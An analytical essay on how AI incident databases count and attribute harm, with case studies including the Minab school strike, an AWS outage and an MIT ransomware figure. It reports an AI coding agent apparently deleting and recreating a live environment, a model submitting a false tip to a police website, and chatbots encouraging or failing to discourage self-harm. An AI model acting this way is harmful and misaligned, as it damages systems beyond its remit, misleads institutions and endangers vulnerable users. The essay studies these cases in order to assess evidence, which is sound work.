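Estimating how often AI causes harm requires counting harms, and two public databases come closest to doing so. Human editors build the AI Incident Database from reports submitted by the public. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses language models to find entries for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor in news from around the world. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents by the middle of 2026. The OECD monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards", or events that could plausibly lead to harm.

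An entry shows only that somebody, usually a journalist, linked a harm to an AI system, so these totals do not measure how much harm AI has caused. The databases also differ on how strong that link has to be.

### The entry tests

As of July 2025, there was no agreed definition of an AI incident (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) collects the main candidates, including definitions from a third public repository (AIAAIC) and two laws.

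| Definition | Required link to AI | Harm that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An AI system "is implicated" | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment |
| OECD monitor | AI "directly or indirectly leads to" the harm | Actual injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment |
| AIAAIC | Not specified | A sudden public disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that causes or could cause harm |
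| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | AI "directly or indirectly leads to" the harm | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Depends on the category | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with an advanced model, or after people lose control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; or, outside a test, a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk |

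In the invented hospital example, an AI tool moved a patient's scan and she never got the letter. The local newspaper's story would qualify for the AI Incident Database because it alleges a harm and implicates an AI system. Sean McGregor, who developed the database, used a stricter definition in 2021, under which AI had to have caused real-world harm or very nearly done so. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes the database as a record of publicly documented allegations, whose editors do not independently adjudicate every factual claim.

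The OECD's wording requires causation, so the hospital's tool would have had to contribute to the missed scan. The word "indirectly" leaves open how much it would have had to contribute. It might even cover a harm that would not have happened without the tool but was linked to it only by coincidence, such as the car hitting the patient on the 13th.

The EU AI Act uses the same causal phrase as the OECD and requires no better evidence of causation, but it is narrower because the harm must be more serious. The deadlines for notifying the authorities are two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for anything else. California's law is much narrower. Neither the missed scan nor a suicide after conversations with a chatbot fits any of its four categories, although the category for deception requires no harm. New York has adopted California's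 definition for a law that takes effect in 2027.

Mengesha and colleagues note that reports under the European law go to separate authorities with no mandate to combine or publish them, and that the Californian law does not require public disclosure either. The public databases therefore depend on the press.

Definitions also leave open what counts as *one* incident, which Sidhu and colleagues list among the unsolved problems. If the same model fails in the same way for a thousand people, an editor could record one incident or a thousand. The AI Incident Database groups close repeats of a known case under the first report and calls them "variants", so one entry can stand for many harms. The database also requires that an event has already happened. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) calls this definition "eventy" and describes a backlog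 of submissions that did not meet it because they concerned a risk rather than an event.

### One death in two databases

The death of 16-year-old Adam Raine in April 2025 entered the OECD monitor that August, when his parents sued OpenAI.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how a news story becomes an entry. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". Around 1,000 events a day have some connection to AI. OpenAI's models process these events, including lawsuits against OpenAI. A small model discards the events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. Another model uses three articles from highly ranked outlets to write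 a title, a summary and details such as the country and the severity.

No one tests whether AI caused the harm. The models compare the wording of news stories with the wording of a definition. The vote among articles doesn't add much, because ten articles about a lawsuit usually all describe the same complaint.

The OECD's first entry, *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025), accurately reports that the parents had filed a lawsuit "alleging" that ChatGPT contributed to their son's death. Eight months later, the OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) recorded the same death again. Its summary presents ChatGPT's encouragement as a fact, and the machine-written reason for including the event is that a minor's use of the chatbot "directly led to severe harm". The news that prompted this entry was his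 mother's campaign for a chatbot safety law, not new evidence about the cause of his death.

The duplicate arose because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. A model compares each new event with the ten most similar existing entries and can merge them, but it evidently did not merge these two. A lawsuit that stays in the news for years can therefore produce a new entry at each stage.

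Other entries are composites rather than records of a single event. The OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Mental Health Crises, Suicides, and Emotional Dependence* (2025) and *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms and Suicides Among Youth* (2026) each cover many reports and lawsuits. The articles in a third composite, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* (2025), include an opinion column about teenagers who use chatbots as a lifeline. Anyone who adds up entries may count the same death more than once.

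The machine-written text also contains plain mistakes. The OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice for Climate Change* (2023) gives the chatbot's model as GPT-J in the summary but calls the chatbot "ChatGPT-based" in the reason for inclusion. The man's widow said he would still be alive without the chatbot. Her claim deserves some weight because she knew him well, but the model turned it into a finding that the death "directly resulted" from the conversations. The OECD's *Canadian Mother Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Role in Daughter's Suicide* (2026) places the death of Alice Carrier in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, while the AI Incident Database describes her as a web developer from Montreal.

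Human editors at the AI Incident Database handled Raine's death more cautiously. They gave it one entry, which combines coverage of the original and amended lawsuits with OpenAI's response, and wrote in the title only that he "allegedly received" guidance from ChatGPT before he died. The entry still overlaps with a broader one on mental health crises, because both include a New York Times article about ChatGPT users who lost touch with reality.

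Editors also have to choose a date for each incident. The AI Incident Database dates the case of Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide earlier in 2025, to 18 August, the day her mother's essay about Sophie's conversations with ChatGPT appeared. The editors explain this choice in a note, but such choices mean that a chart of incidents by month partly reflects publication dates.

### More entries without more harm

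Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through to enter a database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise it as a failure of AI, record it, and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition.

The losses multiply across the filters. If each of the six filters lets through half of the cases that reach it, one harm in 64 becomes an entry. If publicity raises that share to 60% at every filter, the number of entries almost triples, even though the number of harms has not changed.

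Some harms pass the six filters much more easily than others. A shocking reply from an American chatbot has a good chance of being recorded, especially if the company apologises in public. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single victim can afford to pursue the case, no journalist hears of it, and the lender eventually replaces the model. The databases attribute too few harms of this kind to AI. But none of the filters reliably removes a harm that people have wrongly blamed on AI, so the same database can miss thousands of real cases and still contain false ones.

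A few enthusiasts can also change the totals. Of the 5,866 submissions the AI Incident Database had received, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, gives an example from his own editing. Between May and July 2026 the database gained 148 incidents, and at least 15 of them came from Kosovo, a country of under two million people. He had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and searched back through the local press. He warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harms occur, but adds that the search preserved incidents the international press had largely ignored.

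Nearly every title in that batch includes "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly", and the entry for a strike on an Iranian school, whose explanation later changed, has two of these words. These qualifiers are easily lost when people count all the entries equally. The entries also vary widely in the role AI might have played. In one, a man reportedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body both before and after two students were killed. The later questions show that AI was involved, but they cannot have contributed to the deaths. In another, Google's earthquake alert system reportedly underestimated the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. If that failure led to deaths, it did so because people weren't warned, not because the system created the danger.

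A change in method can also look like a trend. The OECD introduced its current language-model pipeline in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older entries to match, so differences between 2024 and 2025 may partly reflect the change in method. The OECD says that it does not independently verify the articles' claims and that its entries probably represent only a subset of incidents.

Advocates have a strong incentive to ignore these cautions. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk, and those from advocacy groups said that evidence of increasing harm would make their case much more persuasive to decision-makers. A chart of rising incident counts is the easiest such evidence to find.

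### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to replace raw counts with a rate. They asked in what share of conversations where American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm the AI system encouraged or failed to discourage such thoughts or acts. They compared 2024 with 2025.

A language model found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, both about individual suicides, and twelve for 2025. Of those twelve, six were individual cases, three were safety tests in which researchers had deliberately provoked bad answers, and three were composites.

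The model also estimated how many harms each entry represented, for a total of two in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two of the composites, one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. Matches in the OECD monitor also rose, from eight to 77. After removing composites and duplicates, the researchers were left with one individual case from 2024 and three from 2025.

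They then built a separate estimate from figures on how people use chatbots:

exposure = weekly US users × 0.15%, added up over the year

harmful conversations = exposure × share of responses that were undesirable

The researchers estimated the number of users from ChatGPT's worldwide weekly total, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They assumed that 18% were in the United States and scaled the result up to include other chatbots, which gave about 34 million weekly US chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. The 0.15% is OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers inferred from OpenAI's published test results for successive models that ChatGPT's responses were undesirable about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and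 September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Matches in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| Individual OECD cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Estimated exposure | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful conversations per exposure | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

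On these estimates, 1.6 million more conversations went badly in 2025 than in 2024, although any one conversation became less likely to go wrong. Someone who saw only the database matches would have concluded that chatbots were rapidly becoming more dangerous, while the last row alone might have led them to miss the increase in harmful conversations. Parents need the rate to decide whether to allow a chatbot, but a health service needs the total to plan for the consequences.

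The fall in the rate comes from OpenAI's own test results and cannot independently confirm them. The researchers calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's share of undesirable responses, so dividing that number by exposure gives back the same share. The 33% for 2025 is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by how many people were using chatbots in each month.

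Several other assumptions affect the result. OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, and the researchers applied it to all 24 months, so the tripling of exposure comes entirely from user growth. They also assumed that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT's share of users was shrinking and many teenagers prefer services such as Character.AI, whose characters tend to agree with them. OpenAI tested its models on conversations it called "challenging", and models may do better in ordinary ones, which would make the estimate of millions too high. The estimate could also be too low, because models can get worse during long conversations, and many of the people in the reported suicide cases had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot.

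To quantify their uncertainty, the researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They drew random values from these ranges and classified each combination. "Mitigating" means exposure rises while harm per exposure falls, and "escalating" means both rise. Two other classes cover falling exposure. The final weights were 58.6% for mitigating, 9.8% for escalating and 31.6% for unclassifiable.

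The last figure is so high because the method moves weight to "unclassifiable" whenever the random draws give different directions for a trend. Without that adjustment, the same inputs give roughly 82% for mitigating and 14% for escalating. The method also draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers had calculated one from the other. If they had overestimated the number of users, both figures would be too high and the error would cancel out in the rate. The weights are best read as a rough statement of moderate confidence, which is also how Mengesha and colleagues describe the result.

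Even a perfect version of this estimate would count conversations rather than people harmed by chatbots. It includes conversations in which the system merely failed to discourage someone, and most of the counted conversations probably did not end in injury. It also compares chatbots in 2025 with chatbots in 2024, whereas a risk ratio would need to compare chatbot users with similar people who had no chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues accept that a full analysis would subtract any harm that AI prevents.

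Their method works better for self-driving cars, because crashes are counted separately from miles. American companies must report certain crashes to the road-safety regulator, and the number involving injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Estimated mileage rose faster, from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. The mileage is uncertain, but an error in it would not affect the crash count.

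The researchers mostly gave up on estimates for deliberate harms, rightly, because attackers don't report how often they try. For cyberattacks on large financial firms, they assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks now involve AI, much as the MIT ransomware paper had treated whole criminal groups as AI users. But they counted any use at all, which shows only that AI was involved. They found no way to measure its effect, so they published no percentage. For investment scams that use deepfakes, their 2025 total from the AI Incident Database was between 23 and 970,166 victims.

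### What vaccine reports are good for

Medicine has long used records like these. In the United States, anyone can report a health problem that followed a vaccination to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) without showing that the vaccine caused it. By July 1999, the system had received 15 reports of a bowel obstruction called intussusception in infants who had been given a new rotavirus vaccine. The reports were unverified and did not prove that the vaccine was the cause, but officials responded by recommending that its use be suspended while researchers investigated. Controlled studies found that the vaccine did increase the risk, later estimated at about one extra case per 10,000 infants, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October.

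The same kind of report is badly misleading when used to count the injuries that vaccines caused. Suppose ten million people with an annual death rate of 1% receive a harmless vaccine. About 1,900 will die within a week anyway, and each of those deaths could become a report. During the Covid-19 pandemic, opponents of vaccination cited the thousands of deaths in VAERS as though vaccines had caused them all.

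AI incident databases can detect signals of possible harm, as vaccine side-effect reports do. Several similar reports about one chatbot are a good reason to investigate it, even if each report is only an allegation. Vaccine researchers also know roughly how many doses people have received, and can compare the medical records of vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Such comparisons are rarely possible for AI, because any comparable records for chatbots belong to the companies. The signals are also weaker for AI because newspapers choose dramatic cases, while doctors report dull ones too.

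If the databases admitted only harms that AI has been shown to cause, companies could keep cases out of them by withholding information. The evidence is often in a company's logs, and a family may need a lawsuit to obtain it. It is often unclear which company to ask, because the developer is unknown for almost half of reported incidents, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which analyses entries from the AI Incident Database. Companies can also miss failures in their own systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

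A strict test would also remove the near misses and early cases that let people act before a harm becomes common. Wei and Heim list several uses for incident reports that don't require a reliable total, such as discovering new risks and preventing repeat failures. For those purposes, a false entry wastes some of an investigator's time, while a missing one can leave a danger unnoticed. False entries matter more when somebody uses the database to claim that AI has caused a certain number of harms, because each one is then an over-attribution.

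### A court case in the wrong column

A low threshold for inclusion works only if each entry separates allegations from established facts. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court considered a criminal appeal whose brief cited two nonexistent cases. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the lawyer admitted she had not checked properly and could not explain where the citations came from, but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her for possible discipline. It made no finding about where the citations came from.

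The research firm Axis Intelligence nevertheless included the case among 48 incidents in its LLM Production Incident Tracker. The entry reported the lawyer's denial accurately but listed generative AI as the system involved. This broke the tracker's rules, which exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing their source. The rules also describe an automated check that has to find an exact quotation in the court document, but a genuine quotation may not support the category assigned to it. It is unclear whether a person or a program misclassified the case.

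The tracker's guess may well be right. Language models often invent citations, and a lawyer facing discipline has a reason to deny using one. Earlier in 2026, in *Prososki v. Regan*, the Nebraska Supreme Court had considered another brief full of nonexistent cases, which the opposing side blamed on generative AI. According to Divorce.law, which cites a local television station, the lawyer in that case first denied using AI and later admitted it in an affidavit. A denial is therefore poor evidence that AI was not involved. Although recording *State v. Smith* as an AI case was over-attribution, recording it as a case without AI would be under-attribution.

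The case also bears on Mengesha and colleagues' claim that database counts are a lower bound on the true number of harms. They argue that under-reporting is so severe that even a database that counts some incidents twice will usually fall short of the real total. This is plausible for a broad category such as deepfake scams, but less so for a narrow one with only a few entries, where one mistaken attribution can push the count above the true number.

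Better labels would solve much of this problem, and some editors already use them. In the same batch of 148 incidents, the AI Incident Database describes some false citations as "court-identified" AI output and others as "probable hallucinations", so a reader can tell a judge's finding from an inference. For *State v. Smith*, the tracker could have kept the entry and written "not established" in the column for the AI system.

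## Incidents whose explanation changed

Incident database entries usually preserve the explanation journalists first gave for a harm, and that explanation may later change. Whether a claim over-attributes harm to AI depends on the evidence available when it was made, so judging a disputed case requires following the evidence in the order it came out. The most complicated recent example began on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, when two US cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran.

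A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian officials give higher figures. The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military, but walls had separated it from the base for about ten years.

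### Suspicion falls on Claude

On 3 March, Democracy Now!'s *Pentagon Used Claude AI to Attack Iran* (2026) reported that the US military "may have used" Anthropic's tools in Iran, though its title stated this as fact. Journalists had recently reported that the military used Claude, Anthropic's language model, when it captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic was also in a public dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use the model.

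That claim was about the campaign, not the school. An early attempt to connect it to the school came from This Week in Worcester, a local news site in Massachusetts. apolloartemis shared the site's article on a discussion forum under the title *AI Error May Have Contributed to Girl's School Bombing in Iran*, and a reader there quoted the article's "immediate theory" that an AI program had taken the school's position from old, archived intelligence. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, the site quoted a Defense Department programmer who described the department's growing use of a Claude-based system. His remark is evidence about the department in general and doesn't show how anyone picked this target.

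The journalist Robert Wright explained his reasoning more openly in Nonzero's *Iran and the immorality of OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google*. The Washington Post had reported that the Maven Smart System, Palantir targeting software linked to Claude, suggested hundreds of targets as the military planned its attack. Because the missiles hit the school on the first day, Wright thought it "fairly likely" that Claude had played a role in selecting it.

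This is a sensible way to estimate the chance that Maven was involved. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so if Maven had suggested 600 of them, a first-day target picked at random would have had a 60% chance of being one of its suggestions. Showing that Claude was also involved needs separate evidence, because much of Maven is older than any language model. The New York Times (2026) soon reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One described Claude as an add-on, a kind of interface that simplifies the operator's work and coordinates Maven's other parts.

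Other people were less careful. A guest on the radio programme Science Friday mentioned speculation that Claude had mistaken a civilian target for a military one, and the journalist Karen Hao added that nobody knew whether AI was to blame. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* said that many people had suggested an AI error "without evidence" at the time of the strike, though it considered the question legitimate.

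Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* treated officials' refusal to say whether Maven was involved in the strike as evidence that it was. This was weak evidence, because the Pentagon was declining to discuss almost everything about the strike and would probably have stayed silent even if Maven had played no part. When Futurism asked whether AI had a role, the Pentagon would neither confirm nor deny it. Later reporting suggests that Truthdig guessed right about Maven, but the claim was still over-attribution at the time because the columnist had no good evidence for it.

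### "Human error"

Reuters reported on 5 March that US forces were probably responsible for the strike. Three days later, the Philadelphia Inquirer column *AI error or not, Iran school bombing is a permanent stain* (2026) argued that the debate about AI was hiding the guilt of Americans.

On 11 March the New York Times published the first findings of the military's inquiry. Officers at Central Command, which ran the war, had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials told the newspaper that the mistake was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology" and probably reflected a common human error.

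Investigators were still examining whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, according to Futurism's summary of the same article. Officials also said that bombing the school was ultimately human error, regardless of how the military had selected the target. They were making a judgement about responsibility that would hold whatever the inquiry found about the software, so their statement doesn't show whether Maven or Claude contributed.

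The Washington Post published its own account the same day, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). One source said the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area, but could not say whether the missiles had missed the depot or officials had mistaken the school for it. Maven had suggested targets for the campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. But a former senior defence official warned against assuming it had played any part in this strike. He said the United States had spent decades compiling targets in Iran, and he would be surprised if the site wasn't already among them. Planners had added hundreds more in the weeks before the war, and the Post's sources didn't know whether the school was one of those.

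A week later, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor, that the initial speculation about AI had "turned out to be wrong". His sources, former military officials and people who knew about "aspects" of the bombing campaign, described how the military normally handles a fixed target of this kind. The base "would have been" a target chosen in advance, it had "likely" been on a list for years, and reviewers "would have" checked it again a day or two before the strike. If the reviewers had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, but nobody could tell Albergotti whether they had done so.

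An account of normal procedure helps form a first guess, but a strike on a school suggests that something departed from normal procedure. Albergotti's evidence supported the conclusion that people had made serious mistakes over many years. It could not rule out that Maven had passed those mistakes on, and he said Maven could suggest targets.

He also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school. That may be true of an AI system that had been told to look. But the military was already using Maven, so whether the error should be attributed to AI depends on what Maven did.

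Many later writers kept treating human error and AI as rival explanations. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (May 2026), Klare wrote that AI's role was unclear and that the most likely cause was a failure to update intelligence maps. In the same passage, he described a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had ended up on "an AI-generated target list" without adequate human supervision. If that description is accurate, the outdated map and the software were part of the same sequence of events.

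### Four entries for one strike

The OECD's incident monitor, which uses language models to write its entries, recorded several different findings about Claude's uncertain role in the strike. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* lists the strike as an AI incident "[d]espite uncertainty about the exact use" of Claude, on the grounds that Claude was involved in "a military operation that caused harm" to civilians. Those grounds would also cover software with only an indirect role in the operation, such as a program that scheduled the navy's fuel deliveries.

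OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* makes the stronger claim that Maven's recommendations "contributed to a mistaken attack on a school". The supporting explanation mentions only that AI tools sped up and informed decisions across the whole war. A third entry, OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), followed in April and again lists the school attack among the results of Maven's recommendations.

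The strangest entry is OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), dated 18 March, the day of the Semafor article. Its summary states that an AI system, "reportedly Claude, caused a fatal targeting error". Yet the monitor classifies the event as a hazard, meaning no harm has happened yet, and the explanation underneath mentions no deaths. The contradiction probably comes from how the monitor groups articles. Most of the six articles were about Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, and only one described the strike as an AI error. The monitor gave the whole event the most common label among the six, "hazard", but seems to have based the summary on the one article that described an AI error.

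Editors at the AI Incident Database made one entry and listed Maven and Claude as "alleged implicated" systems. Their summary, on the database's *Palantir* page, places Maven in "the campaign's targeting workflow". This accurately described involvement in the campaign, and for most of 2026 the public evidence supported little more.

### Old records and ignored alerts

Over the spring and summer, reporters worked out how the military had lost track of a school. The Los Angeles Times found that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that this tool was not connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Staff had reviewed the building several times since then without updating the record.

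In July CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about old data. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck outdated intelligence. Three sources said that commanders had ignored the alerts for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the strike.

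Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that an officer from outside Central Command submitted the military's own findings in April, but Central Command did not release them. Commanders had also not ordered the detailed intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike. CNN's sources thought both inquiries could have run at once, while a US official said the independent investigation replaced the usual review. The official explained the delay by saying that the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes.

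More than two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings on 13 July. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that President Trump had said in June, "I don't think it was us." He later told Fox News, without offering evidence, that evidence of American missile fragments at the site might be "AI generated". AI, already suspected of a role in the strike, was now also being used to deny American responsibility for it.

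Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Amnesty International USA quotes him explaining that any such use would not have broken the company's rules because "a human made that final call, not Claude." That addresses the company's policy but doesn't establish what role Claude played, since a person can make the final call on a bad recommendation, just as the clerk in the hospital example approved a bad appointment.

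### Bloomberg's account of the review

In September Bloomberg reported, citing people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, that military records still labelled the school a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. Bloomberg also reported that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. According to EconoTimes, specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. EconoTimes adds that Bloomberg did not describe the software as ordering or carrying out the attack.

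This was the first detailed public account to place Maven in the history of this target. Some readers immediately overstated what it showed. Erfan (2026) named only AI in the headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, though his article also lists outdated intelligence and the dismantling of civilian-protection teams. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. The Pentagon had not publicly blamed anything, and its spokesperson said only that the incident was still under investigation.

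Erfan's article cites a Bloomberg report that some staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, which it did not do. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that look for reasons to disqualify a target. Erfan takes this as closing the gap that contributed to the strike, but a later improvement is weak evidence of an earlier fault, and American courts generally refuse to treat such changes as proof of negligence. Whether the lack of a warning from Maven counts as a cause depends partly on what Palantir and the military had told staff to expect from it, which is still unknown.

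Bloomberg's account is also hard to reconcile with CNN's. CNN reported that the platform warned people about old data and they ignored it, while Bloomberg reported that they relied on a system that gave no warning. Both could be true if the alerts and the recommendations came from different programs, or if a general notice about old records appeared so often that staff stopped reading it. The two accounts suggest different remedies, since more warnings would not help commanders who were already overriding them.

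"Outdated imagery" may also be too simple an explanation. According to The Decoder, the military used seven-year-old images, which would date them to about 2019. Erfan describes a 2018 satellite image that already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both accounts are right, even the old images showed a school, and a person or a system failed to recognise it.

Representative Jason Crow asked the Pentagon to give him a publication date for the review by 26 October. Bloomberg had reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections to publish it. On 23 October the retired general David Petraeus said that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the decision. The Pentagon had not published the review by then and apparently still hasn't.

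### What Maven changed

If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven probably contributed to the strike by recommending the site to people who trusted the system too much. It was a but-for cause only if the strike would not have happened without it.

Whether Maven was a but-for cause of the attack on the school depends on what would have happened without it. If the same officers had compiled an equally long list by hand from the same database, the school would still have had the wrong label. Earlier reviewers had failed to correct that label, so the officers might well have attacked the school anyway, in which case Maven was not a but-for cause. But if staff could have prepared only 300 targets for the first day without Maven, instead of about 1,000, they might have left the school off the list or had hours instead of minutes to look at it. In that case, Maven was a but-for cause even though it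 had correctly copied the database entry.

The second comparison is probably closer to what the military would have done, since Maven's speed was the reason for using it. But nobody outside the Pentagon knows how many targets commanders would have insisted on without it.

There is much less evidence about Claude. Bloomberg's findings, as EconoTimes reports them, concern Maven and don't mention Claude. The claim that Claude caused the targeting error went beyond the evidence in March and still does. The claim that humans and not AI were to blame also went beyond the evidence in March, and the leaks from the review are now evidence against it.

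### The outage that Amazon blamed on a user

The dispute about an outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, is mostly about what to call the incident, whereas in the Minab case people disagreed about what had happened.

In December 2025, Amazon's Cost Explorer, which customers use to track spending, went down for about 13 hours in one of the company's 39 geographic regions. The following February, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "not AI as the story claims". A column from later that month, longform.social's *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* (2026), presents both accounts.

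Amazon's fuller explanation was that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. An agent like Kiro usually has the same privileges as the person using it. A spokesperson said the engineer's mistake was misunderstanding how much power came with Kiro's request, not approving it. None of this contradicts the Financial Times, because in the statements the column quotes, Amazon never denies that Kiro deleted the environment.

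"Not AI" is therefore a poor summary of Amazon's own account, since the outage may have required both loose permissions and the agent's action. Whether the outage is called user error or an AI failure still matters, because it affects which repair seems right. The company should restrict what engineers can do if access controls were at fault, and also what agents can do on an engineer's behalf if the fault lay in the agent's choice of a drastic solution. Amazon said it had introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which partly does both.

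Amazon would not describe the exchange between Kiro and the engineer, which is the evidence needed to assign responsibility. If Kiro explicitly proposed deleting the environment and the engineer agreed, the engineer bears much of the responsibility. The columnist thinks it more likely that Kiro asked something vague about cleaning up, but he offers no evidence. Amazon also called the newspaper's report of a second incident "entirely false", so that dispute is about what happened.

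### Eighty per cent of ransomware

The April 2025 working paper from MIT's business school and the vendor Safe Security had a different flaw. It attributed 80% of ransomware attacks to AI by counting every attack from any criminal group that it classed as a user of AI.

That made the result very sensitive to how the researchers classified individual groups. If they had put the group LockBit in the other class, the share would have dropped from 81% to 52% without any new information about any attack.

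The business school took the paper off its website after security researchers criticised it. The changes in the Minab case depended on an investigation, but here critics only had to read the paper's method and look up its references. The authors, the vendor or any journalist who repeated the figure could have done the same in April.

After MIT withdrew the 80% figure, the real share of ransomware attacks involving AI remained unknown. Concluding from the withdrawal that AI plays little part in ransomware would be as poorly supported as the original claim.

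### A false tip in Philadelphia

Attribution can be much easier when the AI system's action leaves a record. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, although it had none. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, explains that Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages.

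Anthropic reported the incident to the police in early October. Officers then found the tip in their own records and confirmed that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Two organisations with different interests therefore agree about what the model did, and the tip would not have existed without the model.

People at Anthropic also made mistakes. Someone decided to let a model practise on live websites, and that decision was as necessary to the outcome as the model's behaviour. But nobody has used this to argue that the tip was human error rather than AI, perhaps because no person typed or approved it.

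The police department rightly objected that unsolved cases involve grieving families, but this tip did not mislead any detective or delay any case. A headline saying that AI had derailed a murder inquiry would have blamed AI for harm that did not occur.

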